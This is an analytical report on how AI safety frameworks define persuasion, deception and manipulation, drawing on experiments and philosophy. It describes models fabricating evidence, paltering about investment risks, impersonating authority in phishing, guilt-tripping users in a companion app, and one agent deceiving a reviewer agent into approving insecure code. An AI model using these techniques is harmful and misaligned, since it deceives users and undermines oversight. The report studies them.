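# Persuasion, Deception and Manipulation in Definitions of AI Hazards

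## Kinds of influence and what a hazard definition is for

AI chatbots can change what people believe and do. They can win a voter over on immigration, persuade a donor to give, or talk a pensioner out of his savings. Governments and AI companies have begun to treat some of this influence as a hazard, listing it alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. But most influence is harmless, and much of it is welcome, as when a teacher or doctor changes someone's mind. Rules therefore need wording that distinguishes harmful influence from the rest, and there is no agreement on what that wording should be.

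The concern is based on measured effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, four of them world champions, although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win cash prizes. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Much of the advantage seems to come from the quantity of information the AI provides. When the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had practised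 against it.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found many documented attempts at manipulation with AI, but little systematic evidence that it is widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans.

### The basic terms

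*Influence* is any way of changing what someone believes, wants or does. *Persuasion* is influence through communication that the target could resist. For example, a buyer who has heard a car dealer's pitch can still walk away.

*Rational persuasion* works by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, as when the dealer hands over the car's service records. According to the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the buyer examines it.

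*Deception* means causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of a goal, as a dealer does by winding back a car's odometer. Writers dispute whether deception needs intent. Akbulut and colleagues require the deceiver to act deliberately, while *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a test based only on behaviour, namely whether a system acts as though the claim it promotes were true.

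*Manipulation* is influence that exploits, bypasses or corrupts someone's decision-making. A dealer who notices that a buyer is afraid of missing out and heightens that fear until she signs is manipulating her, even if he tells her nothing false. Her fear is a *cognitive vulnerability*, meaning any bias, mental shortcut, emotional state or personal circumstance that makes someone's judgement easier to distort. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation in terms of such vulnerabilities, while rival accounts emphasise hidden influence or pressure.

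*Coercion* is influence by force or threat, which leaves the target no acceptable alternative. If the dealer threatens to hurt the buyer's family, she has no options left to weigh, so coercion is not a form of persuasion.

Most of this vocabulary follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and treats deception as a special case of manipulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents steer one another, instead treats persuasion, deception and coercion as three separate processes.

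The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* cautions against defining manipulation as all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion. Whether all such influence is manipulative is an open question, and anyone who thinks it is, and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence. Few people would accept that. Real conversations also mix different kinds of influence. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about her body.

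Writers use "persuasion" in a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense covers any influence by communication that the target could resist, honest or not. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a few writers go further and include force and threats. The narrow sense covers only honest argument, so a swindler does not persuade his victims. A reader with the narrow sense in mind would therefore take "This model is highly persuasive" as praise for arguing well, while a reader with the broad sense in mind could take it as a warning.

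"Persuasion" has its broad sense here, mainly for a practical reason. Experiments on the subject mostly measure how far people's opinions move, and a five-point shift could come from either sound evidence or a lie. Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation but named their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy", because honest argument might also have contributed to the changes.

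### What a hazard definition does

A hazard definition is the wording that determines what falls within a risk category in a law, a code of practice or a company's safety framework. A series of decisions depends on that wording.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names "harmful manipulation" as a risk domain, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and describes a level of capability at which a model could contribute to severe harm in that domain. Google's staff run early warning evaluations to see how close a new model is to that level. If the results cross an alert threshold, the company has to analyse the risk and work out a response. If the model has reached the level, the company must develop safeguards and write a safety case, which is an argument from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside Google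 must agree before the model goes to outside users, and the company allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing the risk across the organisation. The definition therefore determines which capabilities Google tests, which results trigger safeguards and who is accountable for the outcome, and an ability that falls outside its wording triggers none of these steps.

The wording of a definition also affects what researchers measure. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its method but also care about its results, so in nine experiments with 10,101 people they measured both how often the model used manipulative techniques and how far participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict the size of these changes. A team whose definition mentioned only results could have skipped counting techniques, and might well have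 been concerned about a different model.

The history of a single category at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrates both ways of getting the scope wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included a category called "persuasion", which covered risks from "convincing people to change their beliefs" or to act on them. OpenAI graded models by comparison with human persuaders:

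| Risk level | A model's content is as persuasive as |
|---|---|
| Low | a low-quality article |
| Medium | an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a typical person |
| High | a "country-wide change agent" |
| Critical | something able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |

The company could release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place.

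This definition was too broad. Its first three levels did not depend on whether the content was true or the method fair. A model that became very good at presenting honest evidence would have risen through the same levels as one that became good at swindling people, and at "high" OpenAI would have had to make it less persuasive or withhold it. OpenAI had a reason for the broad definition, since cheap and competent persuasion helps scammers as much as campaigners. It also put its tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up money, secrets or access) in the same category, but a single score cannot distinguish between persuasion, deception and social engineering.

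Later results make the difficulty less hypothetical. Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI systems instructed to persuade by providing information, and these systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than randomly recruited members of the public did. That is well above one of the two benchmarks for "medium". It is unclear whether it amounts to a "country-wide change agent", because the phrase has no obvious measure. Overly broad rules can also do harm outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation will probably curtail beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI too.

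In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the framework and kept three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". These criteria fit a cyberattack better than a slow shift in public opinion.

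The substitutes are real controls, but none of them depends on a measured capability. The framework has no persuasion threshold that would require OpenAI to add safeguards before release, however skilled a model becomes at talking people out of their money. Cybersecurity, by contrast, is a tracked category. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the model Astra had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

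In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called the removal of persuasion the big change he was "definitely not okay with", and noted that OpenAI no longer included it even among the risks it was still researching. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more cautious. Quoted in Fortune (2025), he suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue, or deal with it through its existing usage rules. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the categories may change again.

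### Seven test cases

Definitions of manipulation and deception are easy to accept in the abstract but harder to apply. This report applies each definition to the same seven cases, which follow.

1. The investment scam: a chatbot poses as a friend and wins the trust of a retired man. It then talks him into putting his savings into a fake investment.
2. The password email: an AI system writes to an employee in the name of her company's IT staff. She takes the message for genuine and sends back her password.
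3. The accurate campaign: a chatbot talks with a very large number of voters and moves many of them towards one side. Everything it tells them is true, but it leaves out the facts that favour the other side.
4. The fabricated campaign: the chatbot holds the same kind of conversations and moves just as many voters. This time the facts are invented.
5. The pleading companion: a user of a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, tries to log off. The app tells her how lonely it will be without her, and she feels guilty for leaving.
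6. The conspiracy correction: a man believes a false conspiracy theory, and a chatbot answers his arguments with evidence. By the end of the conversation he has given the theory up.
7. The honest error: an assistant states a falsehood with no aim of misleading anyone. The user relies on it and loses money.

Most of these closely resemble cases from real life or experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe criminals who use AI-generated content to get money or sensitive information from people, and they reprint a fraudulent email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-written profile of its target. The email invites a researcher to collaborate on a project about AI and cybersecurity and asks her to click a link. Bengio and colleagues also report that companion apps have tens of millions of users, and that several studies link products built to maximise engagement with psychological dependence.

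The companion's method, the guilt trip, is an old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it among the everyday tactics that people call manipulative, but adds that making someone feel guilty about a plan that really is seriously immoral may not be manipulative.

The conspiracy correction is based on an experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarise, in which 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI system. After three exchanges, their belief had fallen by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. That drop is much smaller than the full conversion in the test case.

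The nearest evidence on the two campaigns comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models argued political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The accurate and the fabricated campaign are therefore simplified cases that differ only in whether their claims are true. A real campaign that pushed a chatbot to persuade as hard as it could would probably fall between them, with mostly true claims and a growing share of false ones.

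## Rational persuasion: changing minds with reasons and evidence

The accurate campaign and the conspiracy correction both change minds by presenting facts, which is roughly what most people mean by honest argument. Whether both count as rational persuasion depends on how strictly one defines the term.

El-Sayed and colleagues define rationally persuasive AI output as output that reaches users in a manner likely to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and that does so by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Their definition of manipulative output begins with the same first condition, so only the second distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. The second condition concerns what the user receives and sets no requirement for what the persuader wants or leaves out, or for how long the user has to think.

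Akbulut and colleagues build on this work by also requiring that the persuader's goals be transparent and that the target have room for reflective deliberation, meaning that she can stop and weigh what she has heard. Suppose the chatbot in the accurate campaign presents itself as a neutral information service while working for one side. It meets the 2024 definition because its facts are true and relevant, but it fails the 2026 definition because it hides its goal.

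The chatbot is not necessarily manipulating anyone. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening the target's capacity to reason, and a secretive source can state a fact without doing that. A good deal of AI persuasion may fit neither of their two definitions.

### Why honest argument seems harmless

El-Sayed and colleagues cite Blumenthal-Barby, who wrote in 2012 that rational persuasion is "always permissible" on the standard view in bioethics. On this view, someone who offers evidence relies on the listener's own judgement and so respects her as a person who can decide for herself. The method therefore does her no wrong, although the belief she arrives at may still lead to harm. Political theorists hold a similar ideal. Habermas wrote that only the better argument should have force in a perfect deliberation.

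It does not quite follow that persuasion does no wrong if it respects a person's reason. A salesman who corners a widow at her husband's funeral with sound arguments about pensions respects her reason but still treats her badly. However, he is only being tactless, which no safety framework needs to cover.

The claim that evidence works through the listener's judgement is less secure. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. "You will save £200 a year by switching" and "You are losing £200 a year by not switching" can both be true of the same tariff, but the second will probably persuade more customers to switch. Since the evidence is identical, the extra customers are responding to the wording. A true and relevant message can therefore persuade people partly through a bias.

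### Whether an emotional appeal can be rational

El-Sayed and colleagues count some emotional appeals as rational persuasion, whereas the everyday contrast between reason and feeling would exclude them all. They argue that emotions inform reasoning in many contexts and that good deliberation takes relevant ones into account. They also cite research suggesting that advice to "be rational" can steer people away from the choices that would serve them best.

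A workable test of an emotional appeal is whether the feeling fits a true and relevant fact. A doctor who tells a smoker how frightened his daughter is gives him a reason to stop, because her fear is real and he cares about it. The pleading companion app makes its user feel guilty for leaving it lonely, but nobody has good grounds to think it feels lonely. If it doesn't, her guilt gives her no reason to stay online. The test has a limit, because even a fitting emotion can become too strong for someone to think clearly. If the doctor kept going until the smoker panicked, the smoker would no longer be weighing the facts, even though they hadn't changed.

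This question matters more for companion apps than for political campaigns, where facts seem to have more effect than feelings.

### What made the models persuasive

The largest test of political persuasion by AI is the *Levers* study, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Its models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. *Levers* compared participants' final agreement ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

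Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction was to be persuasive. Another was to use facts, and several came from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values. The instruction to use facts moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing moved it less than the basic instruction did. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

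The best predictor of persuasion was the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions tested.

People seem to respond to evidence, which is encouraging for rational persuasion, but much of the evidence was wrong. A search-enabled model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts raised its claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and lowered the accurate share from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of the claims inaccurate.

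The false claims probably did not cause the extra persuasion. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones were no more persuasive. They also told one model to fabricate information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. That test is weak because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. A model pushed to produce more and more facts may make false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

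The case for honest argument assumed that listeners' judgement would filter out false claims. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, that filtering is not happening.

A second group of experiments took place around real elections. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in Nature, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The experiments covered the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted candidate preference by more than video advertisements typically do. They lasted only three to five rounds, yet roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the paper.

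Here too, much of the persuasion came from facts. Nature Asia (2025) reports that arguments about policy were more persuasive than arguments about the candidates' personalities, and that in all three countries the models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai point out that models can make such errors even when explicitly told to be truthful. One side may therefore find it harder than the other to run an accurate campaign, even if both intend to be honest.

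Neither group of experiments closely resembles a real campaign. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and doubt whether people would voluntarily sustain long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a study. The results are good evidence of how a conversation can affect someone who stays in it, but much weaker evidence of how many voters would stay in one.

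### True facts from one side only

The accurate campaign leaves out whatever favours the other side. The 2024 definition requires relevant facts but not all of them, and a stricter rule would be unworkable because no conversation contains every relevant fact. One-sidedness can also be fair. A barrister, for example, presents only her client's case, but the jury also hears from her opponent. Lisa Argyle's ideal of democratic persuasion has a similar requirement. She explains in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the better argument can prevail only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A voter who talks to both parties' chatbots, rather than just one, is in roughly the position of a juror.

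In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's influence against a baseline of one-sided information. Their control group read information cards instead of talking to a model, and even those cards favoured one option.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, on how far true facts can mislead. Several of the researchers had worked on the original conspiracy-correction experiment, which only tried to reduce belief. In the new experiments, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o and measured belief from 0 to 100.

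| Model and instruction | Change in belief when the model argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the model was not instructed to be accurate, arguing people out of a false theory changed their beliefs no more on average than arguing them into one, although it produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of the people the model argued out of a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those it argued into one.

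Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by roughly two-thirds, while arguing against one remained almost as effective as before. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. But when it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% of standard GPT-4o's. Even in the most accurate quarter of these conversations, belief in the theory rose by about five points.

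Costello and colleagues suggest that the model achieved this by emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true claims side by side so that they implied something false. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and is arguably a form of deception. They distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion, and find that local truth is a poor guide to global truth.

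Checking each fact separately is therefore not enough. A better test is whether the missing facts would change the mind of someone who considered them carefully. When the chatbot corrects a conspiracy theory, it may leave out an odd detail that believers like to cite, but a full account of that detail would not change its conclusion. A model that uses true facts to argue that the moon landing was faked would fail the test, because the context it leaves out refutes its argument.

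The test is much harder to apply to the accurate campaign. If a chatbot tells voters how much a tax cut would save them but not how it would affect hospitals, the omission clearly matters. Yet two voters who know both facts can still reasonably disagree, because they value lower taxes and better hospitals differently. A fact-checker can establish that the campaign left out something important, but not how the voters would have decided had they known it.

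### Facts that come faster than anyone can check them

At 25 claims in nine minutes, a listener would hear a new checkable claim about every 22 seconds. Costello and colleagues conclude that people cannot check whether claims are true in the middle of a conversation, and their fourth experiment supports this. In it, they allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When Gemini 3 Pro argued for a conspiracy, 89% of its claims were false, and belief still rose by 16 points. For Grok 4, the figures were 82% and 21 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

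The people who believed these claims were not necessarily unreasonable. People get most of their knowledge from sources they have never checked, and trusting a source can be rational if that trust depends on how accurate the source has been. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's trust works this way in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Helpful assistants always argued for the right answer, and unhelpful ones always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

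The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students, choosing between two options, had answered only 47% of them correctly, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the assistant against. Arguing for the truth did help when participants were already very confident in their answers. People will probably do better on subjects they know well. But politics resembles the condition without feedback, since nobody promptly tells voters which of a chatbot's claims about immigration were wrong.

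These results make it hard to apply the 2026 definition's requirement that the evidence withstand the target's scrutiny. If the target must actually scrutinize the evidence, very few dense conversations qualify, and even the conspiracy correction might not. If the evidence only has to withstand the scrutiny she would give it if she had time, accurate arguments qualify however quickly they are presented.

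The second reading fits the evidence better. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues followed the pro-conspiracy conversations with another in which a model rebutted the false claims. Belief dropped by 19 points, ending almost 6 points below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, they ran corrections after the anti-conspiracy conversations, and the reduction in belief persisted. Scrutiny therefore undid the effect of the dishonest arguments but not that of the honest ones, though only because the researchers provided it.

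Speed still matters on this reading, because it determines whether people have time to check a chatbot's claims before acting on them. A man who gives up a conspiracy theory can look up the chatbot's sources the next day and change his mind again with little lost, but a voter who talks to a chatbot on her way to the polling station may not check its sources until after she has voted, when she cannot change her vote.

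### Honest arguments with a hidden goal

The best reason for leaving motives out of the definition is that they do not affect whether an argument is sound or a claim is true. A true statistic is still true if a political party paid for it. But a listener who cannot check every claim has to judge partly by the source, and knowing what the source wants helps her look for what was left out. A persuader who hides a goal therefore withholds a fact that is relevant to judging the evidence.

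When people are told that a model may have a hidden goal, they take it into account. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which models tried to shift the political attitudes of 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. Without the warning, attitudes shifted by roughly eight points, and the warning cut that shift by about 48%. Also telling some participants which way the model would push them had no detectable further effect, and general trust in AI did not fall significantly. The warning also mentioned honest mistakes, so learning about a possible hidden goal may not account for the whole reduction.

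People are unlikely to detect the goal unaided. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the model had instructions to argue only for the conspiracy or only against it. Participants rated the model from biased to unbiased, and in both cases the average rating fell slightly on the unbiased side.

A warning about a source's motives can protect people from a misleading campaign, but it can also lead them to reject a good argument and keep a mistaken belief. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the consensus among economists. Some participants first read that its training data leaned towards sources from the opposing party, and ChatGPT persuaded these participants less.

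Fairness to listeners is therefore a stronger reason for openness than improving the accuracy of their judgments. A listener is entitled to know that she is hearing an advocate, even if she then discounts what the advocate says too heavily.

### The accurate campaign and the conspiracy correction

The conspiracy correction meets the 2024 definition as long as its evidence is accurate, and in practice most of it is. When standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, 4.5% of its claims were false. To meet the 2026 definition as well, the chatbot should tell the man that it aims to change his mind and give him time to think, neither of which would be hard.

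The accurate campaign also meets the 2024 definition, unless "sound reasons" rules out arguments that depend on a serious omission. It fails the 2026 definition if it conceals whom it works for, but it could fix that with one sentence at the start of each conversation. Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their preferences. A campaign that disclosed its sponsor and gave voters time to reflect could therefore satisfy both definitions and still move many votes. Neither definition depends on how many people a persuader reaches, so anyone who wants to classify such a campaign as a hazard has to object to its scale or results rather than its method.

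## Deception: causing false beliefs

The fabricated campaign's chatbot has the same conversations with voters as the accurate campaign's, but with invented facts. Philosophers distinguish lying from deception, although most people would use both words for what this chatbot does and mean much the same by them. A hazard definition that covered only lies would leave out a good deal of deception.

### Lying and deceiving

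The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definitions. To lie is to tell another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that you know or believe to be false. Deceiving therefore requires that someone end up with a false belief, while lying does not. If the employee who gets the password email sees that it is fake and deletes it, the sender has lied to her but has not deceived her.

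A lie can turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to protect a comrade by telling his guards that the man is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes to be false. But the man is there, so the guards end up with a true belief and arrest him. Some philosophers also argue that lying doesn't require an intention to deceive. For example, a witness who fears the defendant's associates may give false testimony without wanting or expecting anyone in court to believe it.

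Deceiving someone without lying is just as easy. A householder who packs a bag in plain view so that a thief will think she is going away deceives him without making a statement. Silence can deceive too. Many philosophers also count keeping a false belief alive as deception. On their view, a chatbot deceives a customer if it detects that he wrongly thinks his savings are insured and changes the subject to stop him finding out.

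Under the traditional definition, the honest error is not deception because the assistant does not aim to mislead anyone. Writers dispute whether that aim is necessary, and *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) holds that AI systems cannot lie, since a lie implies knowing the truth. Researchers who measure deception in AI models still need a working boundary. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how deception in language models relates to their confidence, exclude honest mistakes, open refusals to disclose something, and one-sided arguments that contain no fabrication or deliberately misleading framing. They also exclude harmful advice that a model gives openly, so one that tells a user how to hurt himself and accurately describes what will happen is dangerous but does not count as deceptive.

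### Misleading with true statements

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had glandular fever for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Mary has paltered, meaning that she has used a true statement to try to mislead John. If he concludes that she has not seen Valentino, she has deceived him without lying.

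*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant based on GPT-4o-mini that recommended an investment fund by pointing to its strong past returns and left out its high risks. An investor could lose as much by relying on this half-truth as by relying on a lie.

However, not every omission is deceptive. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, distinguishes deceiving someone from merely keeping them in the dark. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson, who thinks withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. An investor who asks for advice expects to hear about the risks, so the assistant's omission meets this condition.

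The same test applies to the accurate campaign. Voters have little reason to expect the other party's best facts from a chatbot that says it works for one party. But they do have reason to expect them if it presents itself as a neutral guide to the election, so its omissions are then deceptive even if every sentence is true.

### False identity

A person who wears a police uniform without being a police officer can deceive without lying, because he makes no statement. An academic who books a restaurant table as "Dr." uses a genuine title, but may be hoping that the staff will take him for a wealthy physician.

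The password email works mainly through false identity. It needs no good argument, because the employee thinks her IT department is entitled to ask. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists this technique among 42 persuasion strategies as "authority impersonation". The persuader speaks as an outside official body that has the right to give the target orders, and then issues an order.

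AI agents also exaggerate their own abilities or access. When *Inter-Agent Influence* had AI agents try to deceive other agents, about 10% of the attempts included a false claim of this kind.

An AI system can pose as a human without claiming to be one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment on persuasion in quizzes. They instructed a model to write casually, forget punctuation and make the occasional typo, as if typing in a hurry. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and the typos could lead them to believe wrongly that it was a person, even though a typo asserts nothing.

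A false identity can do more damage than a false claim because it affects how the target judges everything else the deceiver says. The retired man in the investment scam cannot audit a fund, so he relies on his friend's word. If he learned that the fund's figures were wrong, he might ask his friend to explain them, but he would probably stop listening if he learned that the friend was a chatbot run by criminals.

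### Indifference to truth

Someone can also mislead people without knowing or caring whether what he says is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit, and Liang and colleagues applied his idea to language models. They compared what a model says with what it seems to believe. To estimate the belief, they put the claim to the model as a multiple-choice question and recorded *p*, the probability it gave to the claim being true. They then recorded *y*, which is 1 if the model told the user the claim was true and 0 if it told the user the claim was false. Over many claims, their Bullshit Index is

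BI = 1 − |*r*|

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. A model that always says what it believes has an *r* near +1, and one that consistently says the opposite has an *r* near −1. The index is close to 0 for both, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. If the model's statements have nothing to do with its beliefs, *r* is near 0 and the index is near 1. An honest error leaves the index low, since the model is sincerely reporting a belief that happens to be wrong.

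Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. In their simulated shop, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. The table shows how often one small model, Llama-3-8b, told the customer that the product had the feature.

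| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. The training weakened the connection between the model's beliefs and its statements more than it confused the model about the products. This hurt customers, and paltering did the most harm. The loss in purchase value associated with paltering nearly doubled after training and overtook the loss associated with unsupported claims. These are small, old models, so the experiment is better evidence of how indifference can arise than of how often today's assistants show it.

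The second row of the table is a problem for the traditional definition of deception. An assistant that knows nothing about a feature does not believe that the product lacks it, so it is not causing a belief that it thinks is false. Carson's alternative definition only requires that the deceiver does not believe the claim to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces a woman that it is. By this definition, he has deceived her if the bridge is dangerous. Carson's definition suits AI better, because a model that makes up whatever will please or persuade can do as much harm as a liar without having any view of the facts.

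Indifference to the truth is also easy to miss in tests. *Inter-Agent Influence* scored a claim as false only if it contradicted the documents in the scenario. In one setting, an agent had to get a reviewing agent to approve code with a security flaw. Most of the approvals it won without making a claim scored as false rested partly on statements it had no way of knowing to be true, such as which traffic could reach the system. The reviewer repeated these statements as fact, but they were not scored as false because nothing in the documents contradicted them.

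### A kind of manipulation or a separate category

El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a form of manipulation because their definition of manipulative output includes output that misrepresents information, as well as output that exploits biases and mental shortcuts. In both cases, the output must be likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Akbulut and colleagues keep this classification.

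*Inter-Agent Influence* distinguishes three processes by what each does to the target's decision. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the target takes into account. Deception corrupts the facts the target reasons from. Coercion changes the target's incentives by threatening or imposing costs. The paper lists manipulation as a persuasion technique, not as a separate process.

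Under the first arrangement, the whole investment scam is manipulation. The false friendship and the fake fund misrepresent information, and the weeks of attention exploit the man's loneliness or trust, so nobody has to decide which part made him pay. Under the second, the friend's identity and the fund are deception, but the skill of winning someone's affection is persuasion. Suppose a chatbot only befriends victims and then hands them over to a human who sells the fake investment. If the chatbot never claims to be human, a test for deception might reveal little wrong with it, although the scam would fail without the chatbot.

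The pleading companion app is harder to classify. If the user falsely believes that the app will be lonely, it may have deceived her. But she may know that it is software and feel guilty anyway. Cohen describes a mother who reminds her daughter of the hardship she went through to raise her, to influence a trivial decision that is none of the mother's business. The daughter sees what her mother is doing, and it still works. El-Sayed and colleagues would call the app's plea manipulation in either case, since they accept that exploiting someone's emotions need not create a false belief. Under the three-way scheme, the same plea is deception for the user who believes it and most likely persuasion, the same category as a sound argument, for the user who doesn't.

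The main philosophical argument for the first arrangement comes from Robert Noggle's account of manipulation, which Cohen discusses. Noggle holds that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs ought to be true, so anyone who plants a false one is manipulating. Krstić and Saville (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, arguing that someone who deceives an uncertain victim need not add a false premise to the victim's reasoning but must covertly manipulate their response.

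Cohen disagrees, arguing that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. He imagines a passer-by asking a man in a bad mood for directions to the market. The man knows the way but says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has lied, but he hasn't played on the passer-by's feelings or worked out how to steer him, so it seems odd to say that he manipulated the passer-by.

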